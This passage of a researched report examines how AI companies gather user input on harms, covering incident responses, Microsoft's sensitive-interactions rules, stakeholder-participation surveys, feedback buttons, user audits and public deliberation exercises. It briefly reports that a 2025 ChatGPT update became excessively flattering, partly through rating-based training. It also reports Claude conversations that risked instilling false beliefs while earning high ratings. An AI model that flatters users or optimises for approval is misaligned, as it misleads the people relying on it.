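| 2026 | Court filings showed that Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots. | Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI companions. Microsoft described its Sensitive Interactions Policy. |

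Meta removed its passages after Reuters asked about them, which is fairly direct evidence of a response. The order of events doesn't establish what caused the other changes. Over the same years, more people turned to chatbots for personal advice, products gained longer memories, and new laws took effect. Microsoft links its work in this area to growing use and growing awareness of the risks, not to a particular incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only about 1% of incidents led companies to revise their filings with a specific reference to what had happened.

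Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy applies to a product because of what the product can do, such as remember a user between sessions, whereas a usage policy applies when somebody does something wrong. Microsoft's policy applies before any user has become attached to the product, and it could therefore cover a lonely man who talks to a kind and harmless chatbot every night.

In line with the policy, Microsoft's measures in consumer products include standing instructions to the model, content filters, planned responses to signs of self-harm, age-based limits on access, and parental controls. In its design guidance on wording, Microsoft similarly tells designers not to suggest that the AI has emotions, consciousness or social bonds, and to use the first person only for functional statements. Under that rule, a chatbot could say "I found two articles" but not "I missed you".

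Microsoft's account of the policy describes these measures but not their effects on users. Incident collections are unlikely to show those effects either, because they seldom include people who slowly stop seeing their friends. Li and Bickersteth recommend studies that follow people over time, which could compare users' friendships and moods before and after a product changes.

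## Whether companies consult users, according to surveys and interviews

Companies could learn about harms that never reach an incident database by asking their users, and many public bodies and campaign groups want them to. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International, and then asked practitioners what happened in their own projects. They excluded guidance by private companies to compare outsiders' expectations with commercial practice.

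### What guidance and law ask for

Kallina and colleagues found that the organisations expected five benefits from involving stakeholders. The last column gives examples of these benefits for the pharmacy chatbot.

| Expected benefit | Organisations (of 29) | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the power to decide | 26 | Parents help decide whether the chatbot answers questions about doses |
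| Understanding the setting | 26 | The team learns that some parents measure medicine with kitchen spoons |
| Predicting risks | 22 | Carers point out that they ask on behalf of people who take several medicines |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Customers learn what the chatbot can't do |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | A patients' group checks the answers after release |

A company could learn about kitchen spoons by consulting users, but to share decision-making power, it would have to let them participate. Nearly all the organisations therefore want more than a user survey.

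The law requires much less. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of such a system to identify foreseeable risks, test against measures chosen in advance, and reduce the risks until the remainder "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges. Providers must consider whether the system could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but they don't have to talk to any of them. They also need procedures for communicating with customers and "other interested parties", a requirement that a help desk could meet. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them. The Act doesn't require employers to ask for workers' views, though national labour law may go further.

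Stakeholder involvement appears in the voluntary parts of the Act. Article 95, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" among the possible aims of voluntary codes of conduct. In an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the lawmakers wrote that companies should "be encouraged" to involve groups such as trade unions and consumer organisations in design. The Act also refers deployers to the impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That assessment includes seeking the views of the people whose data a company uses, but only "where appropriate".

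Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July 2026 amendments. A chatbot meant only for questions about pharmacy orders probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

NIST's voluntary framework, one of the 56 documents, lets each organisation decide what consultation is necessary. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, offers guidance but sets no requirements. The software company could follow both, and the AI Act's rules for providers, without consulting parents before release.

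### Whom companies involve

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners, and most of the questions concerned one AI system each had worked on. This was sensible because people asked about their work in general may describe good intentions rather than what they did. Typical end users had taken part in 58% of the projects, and outside experts in the system's field had taken part in 23%. Affected non-users and the general public had taken part much less often. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

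| Group | Practitioners who expected the system to affect the group | Practitioners who involved the group | Involved it, among those who expected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 97 (75%) | 75 (58%) | 60 of 97 |
| Affected non-users | 42 (32%) | 14 (11%) | 6 of 42 |
| General public | 37 (28%) | 5 (4%) | 3 of 37 |

Of the 42 practitioners who thought their system would affect people who didn't use it, 36 had not involved any of those people. Kallina and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often practitioners involved a group they expected to affect and one they didn't, but a test on so few cases could easily miss a real difference. Of the practitioners who expected to affect the public, 8% had involved it, compared with 2% of those who didn't expect to, but only five practitioners had involved the public at all.

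The 58% may overstate how often companies consult the people who use consumer products, since only 30% of the systems were for the general public. Most of the others were for staff at a customer's organisation or at the practitioner's own employer, who were probably easier to reach. A single usability test would also count as involvement.

The sample has other weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, an online panel whose members do paid studies. They couldn't select AI practitioners directly, so they looked for people with related experience, such as coding or interface design, and relied on them to say whether they worked on AI. A quarter had worked on AI for less than a year, and 84% lived in Europe. The survey covered all kinds of AI and has no separate results for generative AI.

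Kallina and colleagues mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting participants, which probably attracted people who cared about it and so inflated the figures. The finding that companies seldom involve non-users and the public is therefore more reliable than the finding that more than half involve users.

### What companies ask users

The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%). In a usability test of the pharmacy chatbot, a parent might try to check whether an order is ready while a researcher notes where she gets stuck. She could report that the text is too small or the menu is confusing. But the researcher might not ask her whether the chatbot should discuss medicine at all, or whether she would rather speak to a pharmacist.

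Such tests also come late, because a team must first have something to test. Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said most outside involvement happened in the later stages, once there was "something that we can give away or show", as one put it. By then the team has usually settled the product's purpose and main features. None of the ten had set a system's purpose with its intended users or affected non-users. Nearly all said their own managers, or a customer's, had set it. Three had used outside views to check whether the purpose was worth pursuing, and none came closer than that to asking whether to build the product.

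Companies often ask users whether a product works for them, but seldom ask which harms matter most or whether the product should exist. A company can truthfully report consulting hundreds of users even if none of them saw its list of harms.

The motives practitioners gave fit this pattern:

| Reason for involving stakeholders | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| To understand their needs | 58% |
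| To understand their concerns | 52% |
| To make the system easier to use | 48% |
| To fit customers' expectations better | 41% |
| To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| To increase public trust | 14% |
| To give affected people some agency | 11% |

Kallina and colleagues treat the four most common reasons as commercial. That label doesn't quite fit "concerns", since a parent's concern could well be about a wrong dose. But a team that collects concerns to improve sales has little reason to seek out people who will never buy the product.

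Developers helped decide whom to involve in 44% of cases, and senior executives and company lawyers in 35% each. Staff responsible for ethics helped decide in 14%, and user experience (UX) researchers, who study how people use a product, in only 9%.

Regulation seems to bring in lawyers more reliably than users. Among practitioners in regulated industries, 59% had involved the legal team, compared with 29% elsewhere. They were also more likely to have involved affected non-users, at 17% (ten people) compared with 5% (three people), but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Since the AI Act contains little about consultation, compliance work probably won't lead to much of it.

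Kallina and colleagues estimated how far current practice delivers the five expected benefits. They rated its contribution to sharing power and building public trust as very low. They rated its contribution to understanding the setting and predicting risks as medium, but only for groups that matter commercially. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a survey of one practitioner per project can't measure whether a team understood its users.

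The profit motive is probably not the whole explanation. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software that academics developed with outside stakeholders. Most of those projects didn't let the stakeholders influence the main objectives either. Academics also have deadlines, and they often settle a project's aims when they apply for funding.

### Signs of change since 2023

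For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at companies developing AI and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. They asked about public participation, which is broader than consulting users. The interviewees mostly approved of it, but they had used few of the methods they listed. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts, about a product's design or usability.

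Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and several of those who accepted were already interested in the subject. If even these people struggled to give examples, participation was probably rare. But secrecy could also explain why they struggled. Three interviewees wouldn't let the researchers quote them, and one suggested that a company could regard its participation methods as intellectual property.

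The study also placed each method on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", a 1969 scale that runs from manipulation to citizen control. Consultation and user testing fall in the middle, under "tokenism", while citizens' juries are near the top. But a method's name doesn't reliably show how much influence its participants have. For example, parents who test a prototype and persuade the company to remove the dosing feature have more influence than a citizens' jury whose report nobody reads.

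User involvement has increased somewhat since then. In their 2026 review of studies of industry practice, Deng and colleagues found little evidence from before 2022 that companies involved end users in responsible AI work. Studies from 2023 onwards describe users testing and auditing products and taking part in red teaming. Some teams collect "ethical user stories", first-hand accounts of using an AI system, and consider them when making decisions. Others use problems that users report to customer service in formal audits. Part of the increase may be due to whom researchers chose to interview, as with the review's other comparisons over time.

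Users' views still usually reach the team through UX researchers or other staff, typically after the team has finalised the core features. Deng and colleagues also note that companies rarely design their user research and support channels to detect harms. For example, if the pharmacy chatbot asks "Did this answer your question?" after each reply, a parent who has just received a clear, polite answer with the wrong dose would probably click "yes".

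The review and the survey by Kallina and colleagues agree on when consultation happens, so that finding is fairly reliable. Neither can show how common early consultation is at the largest generative AI companies, because most of the reviewed studies concern older kinds of AI.

### Whether practitioners can guess what the public wants

Consultation would matter less if practitioners already shared everyone else's priorities. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested this by surveying 743 people selected to match the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Removing those who failed attention checks left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

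Each participant chose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. Among the general public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety and performance, and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. Crowdworkers' choices were close to the public's.

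Participants then rated the importance of seven of the values for particular systems. Practitioners rated most of the seven lower than the public did, but the gaps were at most 0.10 on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1.

If these preferences carried over into product work, the pharmacy chatbot's team might put more effort than the public would want into serving customers who write in dialect, and less into preventing wrong doses. But the survey measured values in the abstract, and nobody observed what the practitioners did at work.

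The survey may also overstate how strongly practitioners in general favour fairness. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 had answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 worked at one large technology company. About half described themselves as liberal, compared with a quarter of the public sample, and Jakesch and colleagues calculated that this political difference explained about 27% of the gap over fairness. Deng and colleagues mention two later surveys, from 2024 and 2025, in which practitioners ranked fairness and transparency below reliability and safety, which seems closer to the views of the American public in 2022.

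All three groups put privacy ahead of performance, and safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, so asking people about these questions might have changed nothing. The groups disagreed most when fairness conflicted with performance, and the public itself was almost evenly split. Participants tended to put performance first for a medical system and fairness first for a bank's loan system, so a company can't apply one set of public priorities to every product.

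Respondents familiar with UX research rated most of the values as more important than other respondents did. This may be because studying users makes people take these values more seriously, or because people who already take them seriously choose to work in UX research. Unfortunately, UX researchers rarely helped decide whom to involve in the projects Kallina and colleagues studied.

The comparison is now dated. Its four example systems detect disease, assess loans, match advertisements to viewers and recommend films, and none generates text. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners who work on AI agents, also objects that the survey provides little information about why people preferred one value to another. A product team would need those reasons, because a parent who chooses "safety" might be thinking of wrong doses, stolen medical records or a child talking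 to the chatbot alone.

### Why companies don't ask

Practitioners often mention cost. One told Groves and colleagues that for real participation "you actually have to invest before you need something from people". Another wanted more participation but thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority. That is defensible, since a pharmacy's customers, for example, may well gain more from accurate answers than from a workshop.

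Even a team with money may not know how to consult users. Many practitioners have no training in social science and have never worked with community groups. Often nobody in the company is responsible for this work, and it earns little recognition. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who wanted users to help with audits or red teaming were unsure which approvals and safeguards they needed.

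Recruiting the right people is also difficult. To find out whether the pharmacy chatbot misunderstands dialect speakers, the team needs dialect speakers to take part. Restrictions on collecting demographic data, such as ethnicity or disability, make it harder to identify and invite people from particular groups, so rules that protect minorities' privacy can also keep them out of the research. A patients' group or community organisation could help because it already knows its members, though building that relationship takes time.

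Companies also want to keep unfinished products secret. Deng and colleagues found that leaders are often reluctant to show experimental features to outsiders without a clear process for managing the risks. This worry is understandable but not an absolute barrier, since 42% of the practitioners surveyed by Kallina and colleagues had used prototype tests with outsiders. A company that lets people try a prototype can usually also ask them what might go wrong.

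Some practitioners hold back from consulting people because they fear exploiting them. An interviewee in the study by Groves and colleagues described how consultation could become an excuse: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." This fear is reasonable, because a badly run consultation can take up people's time and give a product undeserved approval. But companies that avoid consultation for this reason still leave those groups without a say.

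Users may also give answers the company doesn't want. Eight of the ten interviewees in the study by Kallina and colleagues said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the company's reputation. He also described pressure to "get the answers that we want". A practitioner told Groves and colleagues that superiors had told the team to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

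These two anecdotes come from small samples but separate studies. Both describe a problem that more money or better recruitment wouldn't solve. In the survey, 23% of practitioners named their company's attitude to stakeholder involvement as an obstacle.

It is also hard to consult people about general-purpose models, because the technology has thousands of possible uses. One interviewee in the study by Groves and colleagues recalled bringing members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Practitioners in product teams found consultation easier, because a specific product gave the conversation a goal.

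This suggests that the company building the pharmacy chatbot is better placed to consult parents than the developer of the underlying model, though the company may be unable to change the model.

### The case for usage data and experts

A company might reply that it has better sources than users' opinions. Usage logs show what people do, which can differ from what they say in an interview. Parents invited to discuss a chatbot for pharmacy orders might never mention doses, while the logs from its first week could contain hundreds of questions about them. Logs also cover far more people than any workshop, at little extra cost, and can reveal rare problems that twenty parents would be unlikely to encounter.

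But logs exist only once people have started using the product, when the harm may already have happened. They contain nothing from people who don't use it, such as patients who can't type and miss the old telephone service. They also don't record what happens after the chat. A parent who gives the wrong dose may just close the chat, leaving a log that would look the same as a satisfied customer's. Studying logs closely also means reading people's private questions about their health.

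The argument for consulting experts is stronger when the problem is technical. For example, a pharmacist can tell whether ten millilitres of a medicine is too much for a child, but most parents can't. Experts may also be more willing than employees to object. In one study of healthcare AI that Deng and colleagues reviewed, medical experts worried that companies' emphasis on speed and profit conflicted with medical ethics and patient care.

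Teams may also consult experts to protect themselves. One practitioner told Kallina and colleagues that the team had involved experts "to give us their professional OK" and avoid breaking the law. Experts aren't always easier to consult than users, since Deng and colleagues found that good ones are expensive and have little time. Two teams tried to involve experts in testing models but failed because of budgets and mismatched schedules.

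A sensible company would probably use all these sources for different questions. It could ask pharmacists which answers are dangerous and check logs for how often parents ask about doses. Neither source can establish whether parents would accept a small risk of error in return for an answer at three in the morning. If the company asked parents, it would at least know whether it was overruling them. Their answers wouldn't fully settle the matter, because parents may disagree or underestimate the danger, and Jakesch and colleagues caution that opinion research can't replace ethical reasoning.

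## What happens when users are involved

A company can learn about its users by observing them, asking experts about them, or asking them directly. Its reports can describe any of these as listening to people. OpenAI's work with clinicians on sensitive conversations is an example of asking experts. When companies do ask users, the users' input ranges from a single click to comments on the rules for a whole family of models.

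### Feedback buttons and complaints

The simplest way for users to give feedback is through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Most of the 40 were popular products from large companies, so smaller companies may do worse. Two of the four researchers work at eBay, and the sample included eBay products.

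A parent's complaint about the pharmacy chatbot can lead to a fix only if she notices the problem and finds the button to report it. Someone then has to read the complaint, treat it as a fault and pass it to a team that can fix it. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Some products hid the button in a menu or showed it only when the user moved the mouse over the answer. Others had it on the website but not in the mobile version. Frik and colleagues also gave 13 eBay users an imaginary problem and watched them try to report it with a prototype. People with an unhelpful answer readily clicked the thumbs. But some of those with a more serious problem skipped the thumbs, especially if they saw them as a simple vote, and searched the menus for a way to report it or wanted to tell the chatbot. If the parent told the pharmacy chatbot, it might apologise without anyone at the company learning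 of the problem.

When products offered a list of reasons after a thumbs-down, the list always covered quality, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. The parent could report the wrong dose as "inaccurate", but that category would also include complaints about wrong opening hours.

Some practitioners also doubt these signals. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who build products on language models, 17 participants described collecting user feedback, and six questioned the value of simple ratings. One, who worked on legal research, said such signals "cannot reveal which failure occurred". Some teams add a menu of the complaints they expect, which makes feedback easier to sort, but a harm the team left off its own list will probably be missing from the menu too.

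Written comments contain more detail, but somebody has to sort them. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a product team at Google that relied on a survey inside its product. Sorting the answers by hand took so much work that the team sometimes had no consistent source of feedback when a trained researcher wasn't available. The paper proposes using a language model to sort the answers.

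A complaint that reaches the right person may still not count as a fault. Microsoft classified 28% of its security response centre's 2025 cases as "not a vulnerability", 7.4% as "not a safety harm" and 13% as "AI-derived harm". It used lessons from the cases to adjust its safeguards, especially in Copilot products that handle users' own content. Reports therefore have a documented route to fixes, though security researchers probably use it more than parents do.

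The supply chain adds more steps. When Microsoft deploys another company's application, its teams assess users' feedback and pass it to the developer "where appropriate". The parent's complaint might have to go through the pharmacy chain and then the software company to reach the model's developer, and either of the first two could decide it wasn't worth passing on.

Ratings can also change a model directly. Frik and colleagues report that an update in 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that OpenAI named a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the causes. Users had a lot of influence on the model through these ratings, although nobody had asked them whether they wanted it to flatter them.

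### Observing users without asking them

Conversations can reveal harms that users don't report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that summarises chats to protect privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

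In separate data from Claude's feedback buttons, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on ratings would have counted them as successes. For example, some people had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and apparently sent them unchanged.

But a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. In a few cases, users came back and said they regretted messages they had sent, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Others may have been delighted with the result. To find out, the company would have to ask them some weeks later.

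Microsoft also studies its users this way. Its researchers analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations, with identifying details removed, to learn how people use the product on different devices and at different times of day.

### Users as testers

In user-engaged auditing, a company invites users to search for harmful behaviour. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners from nine companies who had tried this approach. All but one also helped design an ideal audit report and two ways of organising an audit. Most worked on older kinds of AI, such as search and recommendation, though a few had tested conversational agents.

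Nine of the 12 had run studies with individual users, and eight had held focus groups. Nine had used larger-scale methods, such as paying online workers or collecting reports inside the product. They had turned to users partly because their own tests missed things. One team had used fictional personas to imagine its users, but a member concluded that these were "still basically what we imagined". Researchers suspect that AI-simulated stakeholders have the same weakness.

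The clearest change came from a team building a model to predict who would donate to an institution. Its database was full of rich white people, so the team talked to past donors from minority backgrounds. The team then realised that the data favoured privileged groups, and changed how it defined the problem and planned to develop the model. This is a more fundamental change than adding a filter, although the account comes from a single practitioner.

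Five practitioners also used what users told them to win arguments at work. One found that business owners paid more attention to users' bad experiences than to numbers and graphs. But three of the 12 had organised user audits on their own initiative, outside their official roles, and such work could easily end if the person doing it changed jobs.

The practitioners struggled to recruit people with relevant experience and to guide them without passing on the team's blind spots. Counting votes was also a problem. If nine testers find the pharmacy chatbot easy to understand but the tenth, who writes in dialect, gets nonsense, a majority vote will hide the fault the audit was meant to find. Companies also worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal trouble, and protecting a small group of users could conflict with profit.

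*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to solve some of these problems for generative AI. The researchers first watched 11 people look for harmful pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and interviewed seven practitioners. Ten of the 11 had never used an image generator, but they soon began to test their guesses. One typed "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S.", and later tried "in Africa", to see how the pictures changed. Most didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. One noticed more once she tried places where she had lived.

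The researchers therefore built a tool that lets users compare pictures side by side, see what others have found, write a structured report, and discuss and check each other's reports. They had also tried showing people an early harm taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, with an example picture for each harm. They expected it to help people think of more kinds of harm and describe them. This is a rare recorded case of researchers giving a harm list to ordinary users.

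In the main study, 45 users tested Stable Diffusion with WeAudit over three weeks, and ten practitioners then examined the tool and the users' reports. The practitioners found the reports useful for reducing harm and could imagine adding WeAudit to their own evaluations. A report that contains two prompts, their pictures and an explanation of what is demeaning about them gives an engineer a test to repeat, while a thumbs-down on a picture gives very little information. The study recorded what practitioners thought they could do with the reports but didn't track whether any report led to a change in a model.

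### Asking the public about rules

Users who help set a model's rules can have a wider effect than those who test one product, because a rule can affect every conversation the model has. By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, in which ordinary people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views, according to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024). Some of the exercises below were closer to surveys or workshops.

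| Exercise | Who took part | How the organisers chose them | What participants did | Change the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | To resemble the US population | Proposed principles and voted on them | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Representative samples | Discussed principles and answered surveys | User notifications, an approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default |
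| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Representative samples | Discussed AI agents and answered surveys | None named |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | For variety, among people who read English | Ranked answers and gave reasons | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Six companies, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Representative samples | Discussed AI agents and answered surveys | None named |
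| Microsoft's teen workshops | 131 students aged 12–18 in India and Singapore | Not stated | Helped design a guide | The guide |
| Microsoft's youth council | Teenagers aged 13–17 from the US and Europe | Not stated | Shared ideas and experiences | None named |

A past Anthropic experiment came closest to letting the public write the rules. Working with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, the company turned the principles most popular with participants into a "constitution", the list of principles it uses in training, and trained an experimental model on it. It later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

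OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared participants' preferences with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The participants, who hadn't read the Spec, each received between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four ready-made answers to each, and gave reasons. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

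The 80% figure does not quite measure public support for the Spec, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they seemed impractical. They were less likely to change rules that rank above others. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misunderstood the participants, because it didn't show them the final proposals. In pilot studies that OpenAI described in February 2025, about 1,000 people had reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour, so showing people a draft is possible. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something OpenAI is still investing in.

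Meta holds discussions as well as surveys. In community forums run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants read briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. But Meta sets the agenda and chooses topics that affect a whole area of policy, "not just a single product", so no forum would decide whether Meta should release a particular chatbot.

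Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with the three changes in the table. Participants overwhelmingly agreed, for example, that chatbots should use past conversations as long as people know about it. Meta mostly says the forum "informed" or "guided" its choices, and it might have added notifications anyway. A more specific example is mute assist, a speech detection tool Meta added after an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds.

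Participants in the 2023 forum also stressed the needs of vulnerable users, and Meta says this has informed its product strategy. Five months later, according to the New Mexico court records, an employee wrote that the leaders of Meta's AI group had refused controls that would let parents turn off its chatbots. The forum may have influenced Meta's broader strategy, but it didn't settle the decision on parental controls.

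After the 2024 forum, the organisers promised to publish more about the effects and to hold calls with past participants about Meta's response, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In March 2026, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* listed what participants wanted but did not name any product that had changed.

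The newest exercises involve several companies at once. In November 2025 Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in a forum on AI agents. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks but were more open to it if they could approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the event a blueprint for further discussion.

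Stanford's team has announced a 2026 forum with more companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* describes the team's plan for a July 2026 symposium on why people trust or avoid AI. The symposium was invitation-only, for industry leaders and experts, so it would consult experts about users rather than users themselves.

### Microsoft's teenagers and Microsoft's Standard

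Microsoft held its workshops with Cyberlite, an online safety organisation. The workshops produced a guide to AI companions "by teens, for teens" and contributed to materials for parents and teachers. The students seem to have had real influence over the guide, but Microsoft doesn't report that the students changed a companion product. It describes the youth council only as a place for teenagers to share their ideas and experiences.

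The teenagers helped write advice on living with AI companions, but Microsoft's account of revising the Responsible AI Standard, its rules for building them, mentions no users. The 80 or more employees who took part came from research, engineering, policy, security and product development. Microsoft also held workshops with a firm called Ethical Resolve to gather outside experts' views on the Standard and other internal policies.

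Microsoft says it refines its governance through dialogue with everyday users as well as experts, so users' views may have reached the Standard indirectly. But a reader can't trace any requirement back to something a user said.

Workers have a more formal way to give input under an agreement that Microsoft Australia signed with the Australian Council of Trade Unions in January 2026. One of its three priorities is to provide channels for workers to share experiences that inform how companies build and deploy AI. The other two are training and public policy. As Microsoft describes them, none of the three lets workers refuse a system.

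### The objection that consultation gives legitimacy without power

*The Right to AI* (2025) explains that critics call it "participation-washing" when an organisation invites people to participate without giving them real decision-making power or following up on what they say. The organisation can then claim public support for something it would have done anyway.

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) suggest how this happens even when everyone means well. They analysed 22 documents about three public systems in the United States: a tool for screening families in child welfare cases, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's rules on surveillance technology. They argue that institutions record input that fits their forms, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and that demands not to deploy a system at all tend to go unrecorded because the forms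 have no place for them.

These were government systems, and people can usually stop using a chatbot more easily than they can avoid the police. The document analysis also can't show what officials privately considered. But the mechanism fits some of the company exercises well. For example, someone ranking four chatbot answers has no obvious way to object that a chatbot shouldn't handle the question.

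Companies can reply that the people they consulted did change things. The disability principle, mute assist and the revisions to the Model Spec are small but real changes, and the donor team rethought its whole project. OpenAI also published its participants' responses, so outsiders can check how it interpreted them, and disclosed that it had rejected some proposals. It would have had little reason to do either if it only wanted praise.

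This reply addresses the objection that consultation has no effect, but not the objection about power, because the company could ignore the result in every one of these exercises. Pandey and Saxena point out that trade unions with authority of their own backed early participatory design in Scandinavia. Legal rights may not be enough either. Oakland's law gave residents unusually strong rights over police technology, but its own organisers immediately recognised its exception for "exigent circumstances" as a way round it.

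There is a case for leaving the final decision with the company, since it's responsible if the product injures someone. A company that keeps the final decision has good reason to call the exercise consultation, and to tell participants so at the start, rather than describe it as the public shaping AI.

### The objection that users don't know enough

The other common objection is that users can't foresee rare or technical harms. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose once in every 1,000 answers. If 45 parents ask it ten questions each, there is a 64% chance that none of them will get a wrong dose, and a parent who got one might not recognise it. Forty-five pharmacists would recognise the error but would be just as unlikely to encounter it. Rare harms therefore call for large automated tests, whether users or experts do the testing.

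Lack of knowledge is a more serious problem. Participants in the 2025 forum wanted to approve an agent's risky actions themselves, but a parent who approves a dose hasn't checked it as a pharmacist would. OpenAI admits that its participants judged each issue separately, for instance giving views on erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. According to Stanford's summary, participants in Meta's 2024 forum favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. Microsoft's policy on sensitive interactions tries to prevent something close to this. Users' high ratings for risky conversations with Claude also suggest that people may favour interactions that put them at risk.

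Briefings and discussion can fill some of these gaps, which gives Meta's method an advantage over a quick survey. Experts have gaps too. Deng, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and noticed that the pictures mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, and as sad, lonely and inactive. A developer might well have judged each picture harmless.

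Automated judges can also miss what users know. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without users' feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when the model could not have fixed the problem without feedback, language models used as judges frequently chose the worse answer. A team that relies on such judges to check its fixes could wrongly conclude that user feedback had not helped.

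Users also notice some slow or subtle harms. In Microsoft's workshops, 40% of the students feared that depending on AI would make them "stop thinking for themselves". Incident databases rarely record this kind of harm, and the students didn't need to know how a language model works to foresee it.
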